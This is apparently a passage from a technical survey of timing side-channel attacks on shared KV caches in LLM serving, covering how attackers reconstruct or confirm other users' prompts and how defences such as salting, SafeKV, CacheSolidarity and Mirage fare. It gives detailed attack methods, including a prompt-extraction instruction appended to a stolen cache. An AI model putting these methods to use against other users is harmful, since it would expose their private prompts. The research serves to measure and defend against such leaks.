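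Zheng and colleagues also attacked GPTCache, with questions from 13 areas of law. Their program tried possible questions, starting with typical ones, until one was similar enough to the victim's to produce a cache hit. It succeeded for 43% of questions about infringement and for all questions about traffic accidents. A hit reveals roughly what the victim asked, but not the exact words.

### Why the success rates can't be compared

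| Attack | Goal | Oracle | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPeek, nothing known | Reconstruction | Matched length | At least part of the prompt | 95% |
| PromptPeek, template known | Constrained reconstruction | Matched length | At least part of the input | 99% |
| Early Bird, system prompts | Reconstruction | Matched length | One token | 89.0% |
| Early Bird, documents | Enumeration | Matched blocks | Correct decision about a listed document | 89% |
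| Early Bird, person and illness | Confirmation | Similar text | A matching question, after five probes | 95.4% |
| InputSnatch, medical form | Constrained reconstruction | Matched blocks | The whole form, within the limits | 12.5% |
| InputSnatch, legal questions | Enumeration | Similar text | A hit on a similar question | 43% to 100% |

The reported success rates depend as much on how each paper defines success as on the attack. If PromptPeek had counted only complete prompts, as InputSnatch does in its strictest measure, its rate for the marketplace prompts would have fallen from 87% to 31%. If InputSnatch had ignored practical limits, its best rate for whole forms would have been 49%. The attackers also start with different knowledge. PromptPeek uses the same language model as the victim, Early Bird's guesser was trained on similar system prompts, and InputSnatch learned from about 16,000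 patient records in the same format as its targets.

The grid in *Governing the KV Cache* shows these differences, but it wrongly classifies PromptPeek as an identification attack that compares timing patterns across known prompts. PromptPeek reconstructs text from the order of answers. The grid also gives Early Bird a success rate of 100%, which doesn't appear in the original results.

### Documents stored in the middle of a prompt

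All the prefix attacks so far require a match from the first token. This requirement often isn't met in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a service looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, because two users may receive the same document with different private text before it. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a correct guess of a 300-token document saved 17.68 milliseconds if the text before it also matched. If it didn't, the difference was 0.06 milliseconds, too small to detect.

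Newer software such as LMCache divides a document into chunks of 256 tokens and can reuse their keys and values wherever the document appears. The stored values depend on the text that originally came before them, so they aren't quite right in a new position and the engine recomputes some of them. How much it recomputes can reveal information. The grid has no row for this kind of cache, which shows that its list of oracles is a survey of existing designs and that new software can add to it.

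Sun and colleagues describe an attack called SpliceLeak with two stages. The first estimates the length of hidden text. They found that the TTFT for a document of L tokens rises in steps, by about 38.6 milliseconds for each full chunk and 0.13 milliseconds for each leftover token:

TTFT ≈ constant + 38.6 × (full chunks) + 0.13 × (leftover tokens).

In the second stage, the attacker guesses the private text from right to left, starting with the token immediately before the shared document. The researchers report that a correct guess reduces the recomputation, so the answer starts about 104 milliseconds sooner. They recovered all ten tokens in each of 65 tests, using 63 requests per token.

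These figures come from an easy test. For each token, the attacker chose from 21 candidates that always included the right one and tried each three times, which accounts for the 63 requests. The experiment therefore shows that the timing difference is detectable, but not that an attacker could find the right token in a vocabulary of 152,000. The second stage also needs the exact length of the hidden text, while Sun and colleagues report that the first stage estimates it to within 30 tokens.

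In another experiment, the attacker knew the template "Patient medical profile:" and tried five illnesses. The correct one reduced the TTFT from about 1,155 milliseconds to 98. The whole text matched from the first token, so an ordinary prefix cache would have leaked the same information. The main evidence for a new leak in mid-prompt reuse is therefore the 104-millisecond difference.

### Reading a stolen cache

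An attacker who can copy the cache's contents doesn't need to probe it. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) covers this situation, although Sun and colleagues list it among the timing attacks. The paper assumes that the attacker is the service's operator, who has the model's weights and can read the stored keys and values. Even a provider that runs the model in protected hardware may keep the KV cache outside it, unencrypted, because the cache is too large and must be quick to reach.

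The simplest of their three attacks reverses the model's arithmetic. In the first layer, the model multiplies a vector x, which represents the token, by a fixed matrix W to obtain the stored value v. If W is square and has an inverse, then

v = xW, so x = vW⁻¹,

and the attacker looks up which token x belongs to. This works for older models such as LLaMA-7B. Most newer ones store shorter vectors to save memory, and many different inputs could have produced the same one. In deeper layers, the vector also mixes in information from earlier tokens.

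The second attack avoids both problems. The attacker runs a copy of the model on possible next tokens, starting with the most likely, and compares the resulting keys and values with the stolen ones. The right token gives a much closer match than the others, so the attacker accepts a token if its distance from the stolen values is more than three standard deviations below the average for its batch. In the third attack, the attacker adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" after the stolen cache and lets the model continue.

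Block size does not affect this attack, because the stolen data contains a separate entry for every token. The attacker tests at most about 100,000 candidates per token on their own computer, where no rate limit applies. Luo, Shao and colleagues argue that timing attacks, by comparison, are computationally infeasible against 16-token blocks. That is true for free text, but InputSnatch had already recovered forms from such blocks.

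Neither separating tenants nor salting the cache keys would stop any of the three attacks, because the attacker never looks anything up in the cache. The researchers instead propose scrambling the stored keys and values with secret matrices, and report that this increases latency by less than 1% in most cases.

### One KV block, step by step

The three-step model for processor caches suggests a way to check which probes of a KV cache can work. The enumeration here is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. It covers texts that each fill one block and follow a beginning the attacker knows. The victim sends a text u (written V_u), and the attacker wants to know whether u matches a candidate text c. The attacker can send c (A_c) or an unrelated text d (A_d). Nobody else uses the cache, and timings are free of noise.

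| Steps | If u is c | If u is not c | What the timing reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evict c → V_u → time A_c | fast | slow | Whether u is c |
| Unknown contents → V_u → time A_c | fast | either | A slow answer rules out c |
| A_c → V_u → time A_c | fast | fast | Nothing |
| A_c → time V_u | fast | slow | Whether u is c, to someone who sees the victim's wait |
| A_d → V_u → time A_d, in a full cache | either | either | Whether the victim's request needed space |

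The first pattern resembles Flush+Reload and is the basis of the attacks on prefix caches. In the third, the attacker's own request has already stored c, so the final answer is fast whatever the victim sent. For the same reason, a second probe for the same text is useless until the cache entries left by the first are gone. In the fourth, the victim's response time reveals the information the attacker wants, but other tenants don't normally see that time. They may still notice an effect on how long their own requests wait.

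The last pattern resembles Prime+Probe but reveals much less. A KV cache looks up data by content and can store any text in any free block, so it has no address sets for an eviction to reveal. An eviction shows only that the victim's request took up space, which tells the attacker about the volume of text but not its content. A KV hit, however, is more informative than a processor cache hit because it confirms the text itself, while a processor cache hit reveals an address that the attacker still has to interpret.

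A tenant also can't flush a single KV block. SGLang has a command that empties the whole cache, but Song and colleagues assumed that an attacker couldn't use it. They instead sent unrelated requests until the engine evicted the older text. With SGLang's default settings, 15 requests of about 200 tokens were enough. The attacker has to do this before the victim's request, since filling the cache afterwards would evict u as well.

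These five patterns aren't a complete list. Suppose the cache is full and evicts the least recently used text first. The attacker sends d and later c, and d is now next in line for eviction. If the victim then sends c, the engine already has it and d stays. If the victim sends something new, the engine evicts d to make room. The four steps

A_d → A_c → V_u → time A_d

therefore reveal whether u is c, provided that u isn't some other stored text. On a real server, the victim's answer and other users' prompts take up blocks too and would usually hide a difference of one block, though a long document would make a difference of hundreds. As in a processor's cache, the order of eviction carries information that the contents of a single block leave out, so an argument that three steps are enough can't simply carry over to KV caches.

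## Following the time that a cache hit saves

Most attacks on KV caches time the answer to the attacker's own guess. Holding back the answer to every hit until a miss would have finished would stop them but, as with the reference service, leave the processor free for the time saved. In November 2026, Sun and Xiao followed that time and listed four places where it can surface:

| Where the saving surfaces | What changes | What a tenant can observe |
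|---|---|---|
| The request that hits | It finishes sooner and may cost less | Its own timing and bill |
| Requests queued behind it | They start and finish sooner | The timing of its other requests |
| Shared state | Other cached text stays longer, and a defence's own records change | Whether its own text is still cached |
| Hardware | The GPU idles, then runs the next steps faster | The timing of its later requests |

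They don't claim that this list is complete, and their security requirement, which covers everything that tenants observe, doesn't depend on it. Their own attack uses the requests queued behind the hit.

### Why every waiting request moves forward

Suppose a server handles one request at a time, in order of arrival, and never idles while work is waiting. The attacker's probe takes 300 milliseconds if none of its text is cached and 200 if part of it is. Three other requests, each needing 50 milliseconds, arrive just after the probe. A fourth arrives 380 milliseconds after the probe.

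| Request | Finishes if the probe misses | Finishes if the probe hits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 300 ms | 200 ms | 100 ms |
| First | 350 ms | 250 ms | 100 ms |
| Second | 400 ms | 300 ms | 100 ms |
| Third | 450 ms | 350 ms | 100 ms |
| Fourth, arriving at 380 ms | 500 ms | 430 ms | 70 ms |

The three waiting requests don't divide the 100 milliseconds among themselves. Each of them gets the whole saving, because each starts when the one before it ends. The fourth gains less because, after a hit, the server runs out of work at 350 milliseconds and idles for 30. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, a follow-up to the first paper, prove the general rule for such a server. A request that arrives at time t finishes earlier by

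D(t) = b − I(t),

where b is the time the hit saved and I(t) is how long the server has since been idle in the hit case. Once D reaches zero, the two cases are identical. A busy server hardly ever idles, so the lead can last for a long time.

Delaying the probe's response does not change the other four rows. The attacker can also send the waiting requests and use them to learn whether the probe hit the cache, which can no longer be inferred from the probe's own timing.

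Queueing theorists have long known that a shared queue can leak one user's activity to another. *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (Gong and Kiyavash, 2014) studied two users whose jobs each take one time slot. If a first-come-first-served server receives a job at time A and finishes it at time D, then D − A − 1 jobs were ahead of it. An observer who sends jobs often enough can reconstruct almost all the activity of a user who sends them rarely. Giving each user fixed time slots removes this leak but wastes a slot whenever its owner has nothing to run. *An Information Theoretic Study of Timing Side Channels in Two-user Schedulers* (Gong, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam, 2013) found that collecting jobs and serving them in batches also reduces the leak but makes delays longer.

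In those older channels, the victim's jobs delay the observer's jobs, so the victim has to be active. With a KV cache, the victim may have gone offline minutes ago, but its cached text still shortens the attacker's probe, so the jobs queued behind the probe start sooner.

### How steps magnify a small saving

An LLM engine works in steps, each with a token budget. When a cache hit skips some tokens, every later token in the queue moves forward by that many places. The requests behind the hit then usually finish earlier by about the time the skipped tokens would have taken. But a difference of a few tokens can also determine whether a request still fits into the current step.

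Suppose an engine can process up to 100 tokens per step and receives a 20-token probe, 10 tokens of which may be cached. A 90-token request waits behind the probe, followed by several 100-token requests. After a cache hit, the engine computes only 10 of the probe's tokens, so the 90-token request fits exactly into the same step. After a miss, the last 10 tokens of that request move to the next step, which pushes 10 tokens of the following request into the step after that, and so on down the queue. Every request behind the probe therefore finishes one step later than it would after a hit, although a hit saves only 10 tokens of computation. The last request is delayed by less time than the others because its final step contains only 10 tokens and is therefore short.

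Sun and Xiao measured both effects on an otherwise idle server running Llama-3.1-8B on one NVIDIA L40S GPU, using vLLM with its default scheduler. With a 1,024-token hit, all 16 requests behind the probe finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. With a hit of only 16 tokens and later requests whose lengths matched the budget, the first seven of eight finished 156 to 162 milliseconds earlier, about one full step, and the eighth finished about 30 milliseconds earlier.

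On SGLang, cache hits of 256 to 4,096 tokens also moved later requests forward by 9 to 389 milliseconds. On vLLM, hits of the same lengths also sped up answers already in progress, and 16 of these produced their next six tokens 8 to 279 milliseconds sooner.

### How much one probe reveals

To compare observations, Sun and Xiao use the one-shot advantage:

advantage = P(answer "cached" when the text is cached) − P(answer "cached" when it is not).

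Advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. If half of the tested texts are cached, an advantage of 0.98 means that 99% of the answers are right. The attacker gets only one probe per text because the probe itself caches the text. For the 16-token hit, measuring the probe's own TTFT gave an advantage of 0.07, barely better than guessing, while measuring the requests behind it gave 0.987.

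The advantage also quantifies the security requirement. A service has leakage of at most ε if no attacker within the rate limits can reach a one-shot advantage above ε, whatever other tenants do and however the attacker combines the observations. The attacker may hold several ordinary accounts. The assumptions about the victim, such as fixed answer lengths, are needed because the victim's behaviour could otherwise reveal the secret even without a shared cache.

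Whether one text is cached sounds like a narrow question, but the answer limits what else an attacker can learn. Suppose the secret is one of several equally long texts that differ only in one stretch of whole cache blocks, and the likeliest of them has probability m. Then the attacker guesses it with probability at most

m + (1 − m) × 2ε.

With four equally likely candidates and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 32.5%, compared with 25% for a blind guess. The formula holds only if the provider's software uses prompt content for nothing except cache lookups. It would not hold if the provider used a content filter or a semantic cache.

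### Reading the shift on a busy server

When other tenants are active, a late answer may just mean that the queue was long. The attacker can get around this by comparing requests sent just before the probe with requests sent just after it. Requests that complete their prefill in the same step receive their first tokens together, so the attacker can see where each step ends. The earlier requests show how many of the attacker's own tokens fit into a step. If the engine had to compute the probed text, the next boundary falls at a different place among the later requests. A long queue delays both groups alike and does not move the boundaries.

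This works if the engine serves requests in order of arrival, still has the victim's text in memory, and receives no other tenant's request between the attacker's requests. If other tenants' requests arrive randomly at rate λ, the probability that none arrives in a window of length w is e^(−λw). At 2.27 requests per second and a window of 98 milliseconds, that probability is 80%.

Sun and Xiao tested the method on one vLLM server while replaying a public record of conversations from Microsoft's Azure cloud as other tenants' traffic. With no other traffic, and at a quarter and half of the server's capacity, the later requests gave an advantage of 0.980 to 1.000 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, with a few dozen trials per case. An earlier run with a flawed design had given an advantage as low as 0.50 for the shortest texts. Sun and Xiao corrected the design before collecting new data,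 then repeated the experiment with every setting frozen, so they didn't choose the settings to fit the final results.

The probe's own TTFT did far worse. For 1,024-token texts at a quarter and half of capacity, its advantage was between −0.03 and 0.19. In one run, a hit changed the median TTFT by only 1 to 16 milliseconds, while the standard deviation was 43 to 91 milliseconds.

Even when the test has a high advantage, a positive result can be unreliable if few of the candidate texts are cached. Up to half of capacity, a cautious version of the test returned "cached" in 732 of 733 trials with a cached text and in 1 of 782 without. The true false alarm rate could be as high as 0.61%. If only one in a thousand candidate texts is cached, a positive result is guaranteed only a 14% chance of being right. An attacker with a short list of likely texts therefore has much more to gain than one who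 tries thousands.

### Where the reading fails

At three quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the engine had already evicted the victim's text to make room. When the cache was about 94% full, this happened in 26% to 32% of the trials in which the victim had sent the text. A provider that guarantees to keep cached text for a set time would remove this obstacle for the attacker.

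The shortest text that an attacker can detect on a busy server grows with the step budget. On the L40S GPU, with a budget of 2,048 tokens, the theoretical minimum is about 34 tokens. On the RTX PRO 6000, which has a default budget of 8,192 tokens, the attacker's advantage was at most 0.45 for 1,024-token texts and 0.75 to 0.93 for texts of 4,096 and 16,384 tokens.

Large services run many copies of the engine, so whether a probe hits the cache depends on how the service routes requests. Some routers send a request to the copy that has already cached its text, so the probe reaches the right copy. Others, such as round-robin routers, send requests to each copy in turn, regardless of what each has cached.

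| Copies and routing | Text length in tokens | At a quarter of capacity | At half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, to the cached text | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 4, to the cached text | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 4, to the cached text | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 4, round robin, one probe | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 4, round robin, one probe per copy | 1,024 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Round robin makes the attack harder only because it makes cache hits rarer for everyone, so honest users lose the benefit of the cache in the same proportion.

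The attacker can test only membership, which means confirming a text they already have. In one test, a question-answering service retrieved passages from Wikipedia articles to answer the victim's question, and the attacker tried to tell which of four passages it had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time on a server at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance. However, the attacker knew when the victim had asked the question.

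None of these experiments tested a commercial service. In their follow-up, Sun and Xiao tested whether the necessary condition holds on the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini, namely that one request's timing shows when another request has put a heavy load on the system. They sent a prompt of either 64 tokens or at least about 100,000, and timed short requests around it. The long prompt clearly delayed its own answer, but the short requests behind it showed no timing difference beyond measurement noise.

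An observer who can barely detect a request can also barely tell whether it hit the cache, because the advantage for telling a hit from a miss is at most the sum of the advantages for detecting the request when it hits and when it misses. For a single later request, the measured upper limit on the detection advantage was 0.037, so the advantage for telling a hit from a miss is at most 0.074 if the long prompt is representative of the probe. Measurements that combined 16 later requests were less precise. On Gemini, the detection limit was 0.148, which would still allow a hit-or-miss advantage of nearly 0.30, although repeated runs with shorter prompts gave tighter limits.

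These results are reassuring for users of the three services, but they may be due more to the number of machines than to the engines. The providers decide which machine receives each request, so the short requests may seldom have run on the same machine as the long prompt. In the laboratory, the attacker's requests usually ran on the same engine as the probe.

### Why a noisy measurement doesn't close the channel

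*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measures how other traffic affects ordinary probes, which time only their own answer. The experiments ran on a live vLLM server with real users. The main measure was Cohen's d, the difference between the average miss and hit times, divided by their spread. With only the real users' traffic, d was 0.78. It fell to 0.21 when two programs sent additional requests and to 0.08 when eight did, but the decline from two to eight was too small to distinguish from chance. On a model split across two GPUs, d fell from 3.42 to 0.51. Tests on SGLang were inconclusive.

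More load didn't always weaken the signal. In another experiment, Abu Bakar calculated how often a randomly chosen hit was faster than a randomly chosen miss, where 50% is chance. The figure was 65% with no added traffic, 53.1% when added requests overlapped about 61% of the probe's time, and 57.4% when they overlapped nearly all of it. Fluctuating traffic may weaken the signal more than steady traffic because a hit and a miss measured moments apart are then delayed by different queues, an explanation consistent with the data but not proven by it.

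Repeating the comparison recovers part of the signal. Abu Bakar calculates that a majority vote over nine comparisons would be right 89.5% of the time with no added traffic and 56.2% at the worst load. These figures overstate what an attacker could do with a single secret, for which only the first probe counts. Abu Bakar warns against treating contention as a defence, since an attacker can wait until traffic drops.

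Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, drew the opposite conclusion from similar measurements. They found that the TTFTs of hits and misses became nearly indistinguishable at high request rates, "effectively eliminating the timing leak". Their defence, which limits how far users can share cached text, therefore switches off when the TTFT distributions for hits and misses overlap enough.

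Overlapping TTFTs are no evidence of safety. In Sun and Xiao's experiments at half capacity, the TTFTs of hits and misses for a 1,024-token text also overlapped heavily, yet the later requests gave an advantage of at least 0.98. The traffic hid the time saved in the TTFT measurement but didn't remove it from the queue. The two studies used different servers and loads, so this doesn't prove that text leaks whenever CacheSolidarity's protection is off.

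Better analysis can also extract more from the same noisy measurements. *Queuing for Secrets* (Bozzolan, Olliaro and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary websites, where response times can reveal whether a visitor is logged in. On a test server at 70% load, the times for logged-in and logged-out visitors overlapped so much that even 100 measurements hardly separated them. Bozzolan and colleagues estimated the load from requests of a known kind, then calculated the response times to expect for each kind of visitor at that load. On popular websites, this worked better than an established attack that compares the raw times.

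### What a one-block model leaves out

A model that follows only the contents of the probed block can't represent this channel. In the notation of the three-step model, the attack is

evict c → V_u → A_c → time A_d,

where c is again the suspected text, u the victim's, and d an unrelated text sent right behind the probe. Since d isn't cached, the model predicts a miss whether or not u is c, and so discards the pattern as ineffective. The rules for shortening patterns are even more misleading. They would merge the last two steps and delete A_c, the step whose duration carries the secret.

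A better enumeration would treat the queue as part of the system's state and include the timing of requests for unrelated text. It would still need to cover routing, which Sun and Xiao list as a separate channel in their follow-up. When a router tends to send requests to the copy of the engine that has their text cached, a hit can change which queue the probe joins.

Cached text can also slow a request down. Some newer models combine standard attention with a kind that needs less computation and summarises earlier text in a running state. With such a model, vLLM interrupts a prefill at the end of a prefix cached by another account to save the running state there. Sun and Xiao found that this interruption added 11 to 25 milliseconds to a request that reused nothing from the cache. A list of places where cache savings become visible would omit this delay, but the security requirement covers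 it because the tenant who sent the request can measure it.

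## Defences for shared key-value caches and what they leave readable

A provider that caches prompts must decide which stored text customers may reuse from one another, when to send each response, and what to do about a customer who seems to be probing the cache. Sun and Xiao sort the published defences by these three choices and test the main kinds. Most of the defences aim to stop an attacker from reconstructing an unknown prompt. Sun and Xiao apply a stricter standard, that nobody can tell whether a known text is in the cache, so a defence can fail their tests and still do what its designers intended.

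### Giving each customer different cache keys

The simplest defence is to share no cache entries between customers. The engine mixes a salt, a value that differs for each customer, into the key of a prompt's first block. Each later key depends on the one before it, so the salt changes every key, and identical prompts from two customers never match. vLLM accepts a salt with each request. According to Pennas and colleagues, its developers added this option after a public security notice about timing leaks from the shared cache.

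*Governing the KV Cache* presents KVGov, which computes the salt from the customer's identity and a secret kept only on the server. This adds about 1.3 microseconds per request. Salting doesn't protect a semantic cache, because similar questions remain similar whatever salt accompanies them, so the operator has to give each customer a separate index.

The main drawback of separate caches is lost reuse. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that they lengthened the time to first token by 2% to 9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and 8% to 39% for a 70-billion-parameter one. The loss depends on how similar users' prompts are. Reuse between users was about 9% in one collection of chats and 63% in a collection of task prompts.

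Commercial providers separate caches between accounts despite this drawback. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI separates caches by organization, Azure OpenAI by subscription, Amazon Bedrock by account and Google's Vertex AI by project. Anthropic narrowed its boundary from the organization to the workspace. Documentation that Sun and Xiao read in late October 2026 still described such boundaries and listed periods of about five minutes to 24 hours during which stored text remains available.

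### Salting only where prompts diverge

Many applications put the same long instructions before every user's text. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes leaving the keys of these common blocks unsalted and adding the salt at the first block where prompts differ. If that is block k, its key is

h_k = H(salt, h_(k−1), tokens of block k).

All later keys depend on this one, so they differ between customers too. Everyone can still reuse the blocks before k.

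For a prompt of 2,119 tokens whose first 2,000 are common to all users, the engine would have to process 8 blocks instead of 133. The paper estimates a TTFT of 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 149.6 for a new prompt and 32.8 for a fully cached one. That keeps 92.8% of the benefit of full sharing. With 1,500 common tokens, the figure drops to 62.6%. These estimates extrapolate from measurements without the salt and are probably slightly pessimistic, because the same arithmetic would give 182 milliseconds for a new prompt, more than the measured time.

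The paper correctly argues that a hit on the common blocks can't help an attacker tell users apart, because those blocks are the same for every user. But the common part may itself be secret, and the paper acknowledges elsewhere that shared instructions often contain a company's policies and tool definitions. Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker can also still test whether anyone has used a particular template.

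Nobody has tried boundary salting on a real server. KVGov's tests are simulations in which salted keys never match, so the absence of successful attacks follows from the set-up, as the paper states. Current engines also have no setting for where the salt goes, and somebody has to decide where each prompt's private part begins.

### Letting software judge what is private

SafeKV, the system that Chu and colleagues built, makes that decision automatically. Every new block starts out private. Software then examines the text in the background, without delaying the answer, and makes the block available to other customers if it finds nothing sensitive:

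1. Fixed patterns catch obvious items such as email addresses and identity numbers in about 0.1 milliseconds.
2. A language model with one billion parameters examines the rest, which takes about 115 to 125 milliseconds.
3. If the small model is unsure, the large model that serves the customers decides, with the recent conversation as context. Fewer than 8% of requests get this far.

Chu and colleagues calculate the probability that a sensitive block becomes shareable by multiplying the three stages' error rates. But the third stage helps only when the second, a small model, has low confidence, so the small model's high-confidence errors go uncorrected. Its accuracy was about 97% on short prompts but fell to roughly 50% on longer ones with more context.

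A safeguard also monitors how customers use each shared block and makes the block private again if the pattern looks suspicious. It divides the number of different users by the number of hits. The paper gives two opposite rules for this ratio. The design description treats a high ratio as suspicious if only one user had used the block before, while the security analysis treats a persistently low ratio as suspicious. The first rule would catch an attacker who spreads probes over many accounts. The second, which the reported experiment used, would catch an attacker who repeats probes from a few accounts.

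In tests with sensitive prompts, more than 94% of probing periods on average did not let the attacker reliably distinguish hits from misses. Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV from its description because the code wasn't public, and found that their version protected 96.95% of prompts containing secrets. It missed indirect clues such as "I pick up insulin weekly".

CachePrune, by several of the researchers behind PromptPeek, also shares only text that it classifies as non-sensitive. In its strictest setting, it shares only fixed system prompts and retrieved documents. But a service retrieves documents based on the user's private question, so even a public document can reveal what someone asked. Sun and Xiao exploited this in their experiment with Wikipedia passages. A perfect classifier of sensitive text would not remove the problem, because the passage itself contains nothing private.

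### Stopping reuse after a second user

CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, records the owner of each block (the user whose request first created it) and flags the block when a second user reuses it. After that, other users can reuse text up to the flagged block but not the owner's text beyond it. The system doesn't examine what a prompt says.

Suppose Alice's prompt has two blocks of standard instructions followed by a block with a customer's name. Bob sends the same instructions with a different name, so CacheSolidarity flags the second block. If Carol now correctly guesses the name in Alice's prompt, she gets cache hits on the instructions but not on the name. Alice and Bob can each still reuse their own text.

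Pennas and colleagues prove that this hides the contents of other users' blocks, except in two cases. It doesn't protect a secret in the first block, which has no earlier block to flag. It also doesn't protect against a correct first guess, made before any other user has triggered a flag. They estimate that in four collections of real prompts, at most 1.35% had a secret in the first block and 1.5% to 5% were recoverable on the first try.

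Sun and Xiao ran CacheSolidarity's code with the protection always on and found that a single probe could reveal whether another user had sent a given text, with a one-shot advantage of about 0.98. This doesn't contradict the proof, which makes an exception for a correct first guess. An attacker reconstructing unknown text rarely guesses correctly the first time, but one checking whether somebody used a particular document always does if its text is in the cache.

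The flags also created a new leak. A flag's position depends on how much of one user's prompt matched another's, and it determines how much of a later probe can hit the cache. Sun and Xiao used such probes to read the flags and reached an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. With CacheSolidarity switched off, the same measurements gave an advantage of at most 0.1. The proof doesn't cover this leak because it compares only cache states with identical flags.

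### Adding random delays

Random delays obscure response times without changing the cache. In the simulation in *Governing the KV Cache*, delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to less than 1%. They had no effect on a second attack, which the simulation assumes can read the cache's contents without using timing. The paper's own defence, KVGov, relies on salting.

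Sun and Xiao added the same delays to their recorded measurements. For hits of at least 1,024 tokens on an idle server, the timing of requests queued behind the probe still gave an attacker an advantage of 0.986 to 0.989. The advantage fell to 0.67 for a 256-token hit, which changed their timing by only 10 milliseconds.

The delays work poorly because a hit moves every waiting request by the same amount, while the random delays partly cancel out when the attacker averages several requests. Suppose the attacker compares k requests before the probe with k after it. If a hit shifts the later group by s and the delays have standard deviation σ, the advantage is at least

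2Φ(s√k / (2√2 σ)) − 1.

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula ignores variation in the engine's own speed. For a shift of one full step (156 milliseconds) and delays of 20 milliseconds, the formula gives 0.994 with only one request on each side.

Reducing the advantage to 0.1 required much longer delays. With exponentially distributed delays, the average had to be 9 to 16 times the shift, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. A cache that saves 68 milliseconds on a 1,024-token hit is hardly worth having if the defence delays every response by several times that.

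### Mirage: delaying only suspected attackers

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026), unrelated to the randomised processor cache of the same name, avoids slowing everyone down. Someone reconstructing an unknown text has to try many continuations of the same beginning, so Mirage counts these separately for each signed-in user. In its main configuration, every new continuation of a sensitive beginning adds 1 to the user's score, which decays by 0.5% per second. The first continuation passes at normal speed, but if the score exceeds 1, Mirage delays responses until about 97% of genuine cache misses would have finished.

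The defence delays every later token by the same amount as the first, since delaying only the first would make the next few arrive in a burst. It also shuffles the order of simultaneous responses, because PromptPeek and a later attack, OptiLeak, use that order instead of response times. The GPU processes other requests during the delay, so the provider still saves computing time on a cache hit.

Yan and Zhang tested Mirage against three attacks on three models. The attacks succeeded in up to 92.4% of cases without a defence and in at most 0.4% with Mirage. A first visit to sensitive text took 150 milliseconds, about the same as without protection, and a request during an attack took 418 milliseconds. The comparison leaves out the common case of an ordinary user returning to the same sensitive text. Under the scoring rule, a doctor who asks two different questions about one patient record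 a minute apart also exceeds the limit and gets the delay.

The accompanying proof concerns reconstruction. If the secret contains H bits of uncertainty and N requests pass before the delays begin, an attacker who must recover it without error needs at least

N + (H − N) / δ

probes. This counts one bit for each early request. δ measures how much the delayed timings of hits and misses still differ. Yan and Zhang estimate it at 0.06, which means about 17 delayed probes per bit. A classifier that examined the gaps between tokens on their 14-billion-parameter model did better, and the same calculation there gives 0.26, or about four probes per bit.

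The proof assumes that Mirage assigns all of an attacker's guesses to the same beginning and that the gaps between tokens reveal nothing beyond what the first token's timing does. It does not cover text the operator has marked as public or what the attacker learns before the delays begin. Yan and Zhang argue that one early probe is little help in reconstructing a long, unpredictable text, but such a probe can be enough to confirm a known text. An attacker with several signed-in accounts would presumably get one undelayed probe from each. An operator can delay the first visit too, which raises its TTFT from 150 to 417 milliseconds.

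The proof also covers only the tokens that the attacker's probe returns. A cache hit frees the GPU early, so requests queued behind the probe should still finish sooner. Sun and Xiao tested an idealised defence that hides everything about the probe itself but leaves scheduling unchanged, and an attacker could still detect the hit from the later requests with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. They did not test Mirage, but it very probably has the same weakness. This would help an attacker confirm a text more than reconstruct one.

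The costs below come from different workloads, so they show what each group measured rather than which system is cheapest:

| | Tested on | Compared with full sharing | Compared with separate caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary salting | Nothing yet | 92.8% of the time saving kept (estimate) | Not measured |
| SafeKV | SGLang, eight H20 GPUs | TTFT 12% and 34% longer on two large models in chats | 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput |
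| CacheSolidarity | vLLM, mostly one A100 GPU | Average hit rate and TTFT within 5% to 10% | Up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency |
| Mirage | SGLang, three models | Median TTFT within 1.5% for public prompts | About 1.6 times the throughput at high load |

### Why better detection doesn't solve the problem

SafeKV's safeguard, CacheSolidarity's flags and Mirage's delays all react to behaviour, but Sun and Xiao argue that no detector can reliably recognise attackers who use confirmation attacks. Some honest customers send batches of long documents and request one-token answers, for example to sort the documents into categories. An attacker can send the same kind of batch with the suspected text hidden in one of the documents.

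If the attacker knows what honest traffic looks like and has accounts that fit it, a detector that ignores cache hits has to block honest customers as often as it blocks the attacker. If the detector takes hits into account, its refusals depend on what other customers have sent, so a refusal reveals the same information as a fast answer.

### Any benefit is also a signal

Sun and Xiao prove that this difficulty is not specific to any one design. Suppose a provider limits every attacker's one-shot advantage to ε. Alice benefits from a text that k other accounts have also sent. Now replace the text in one of those accounts with a fresh text that nobody else uses. The probability of anything Alice might observe can change by at most ε, because she could otherwise use the difference as an attack. After k replacements, no other account has the text and Alice's benefit is gone, but what she observes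 has changed by at most kε in total. Her average gain is therefore at most

R × k × ε,

where R is the range of possible values of whatever she gains, such as waiting time up to a timeout.

If the timeout is 2 seconds and only one other account has sent the text, an average saving of 68 milliseconds requires ε to be at least 0.034. If ε is 0, Alice gains nothing from other people's text, however the provider uses customers' identities.

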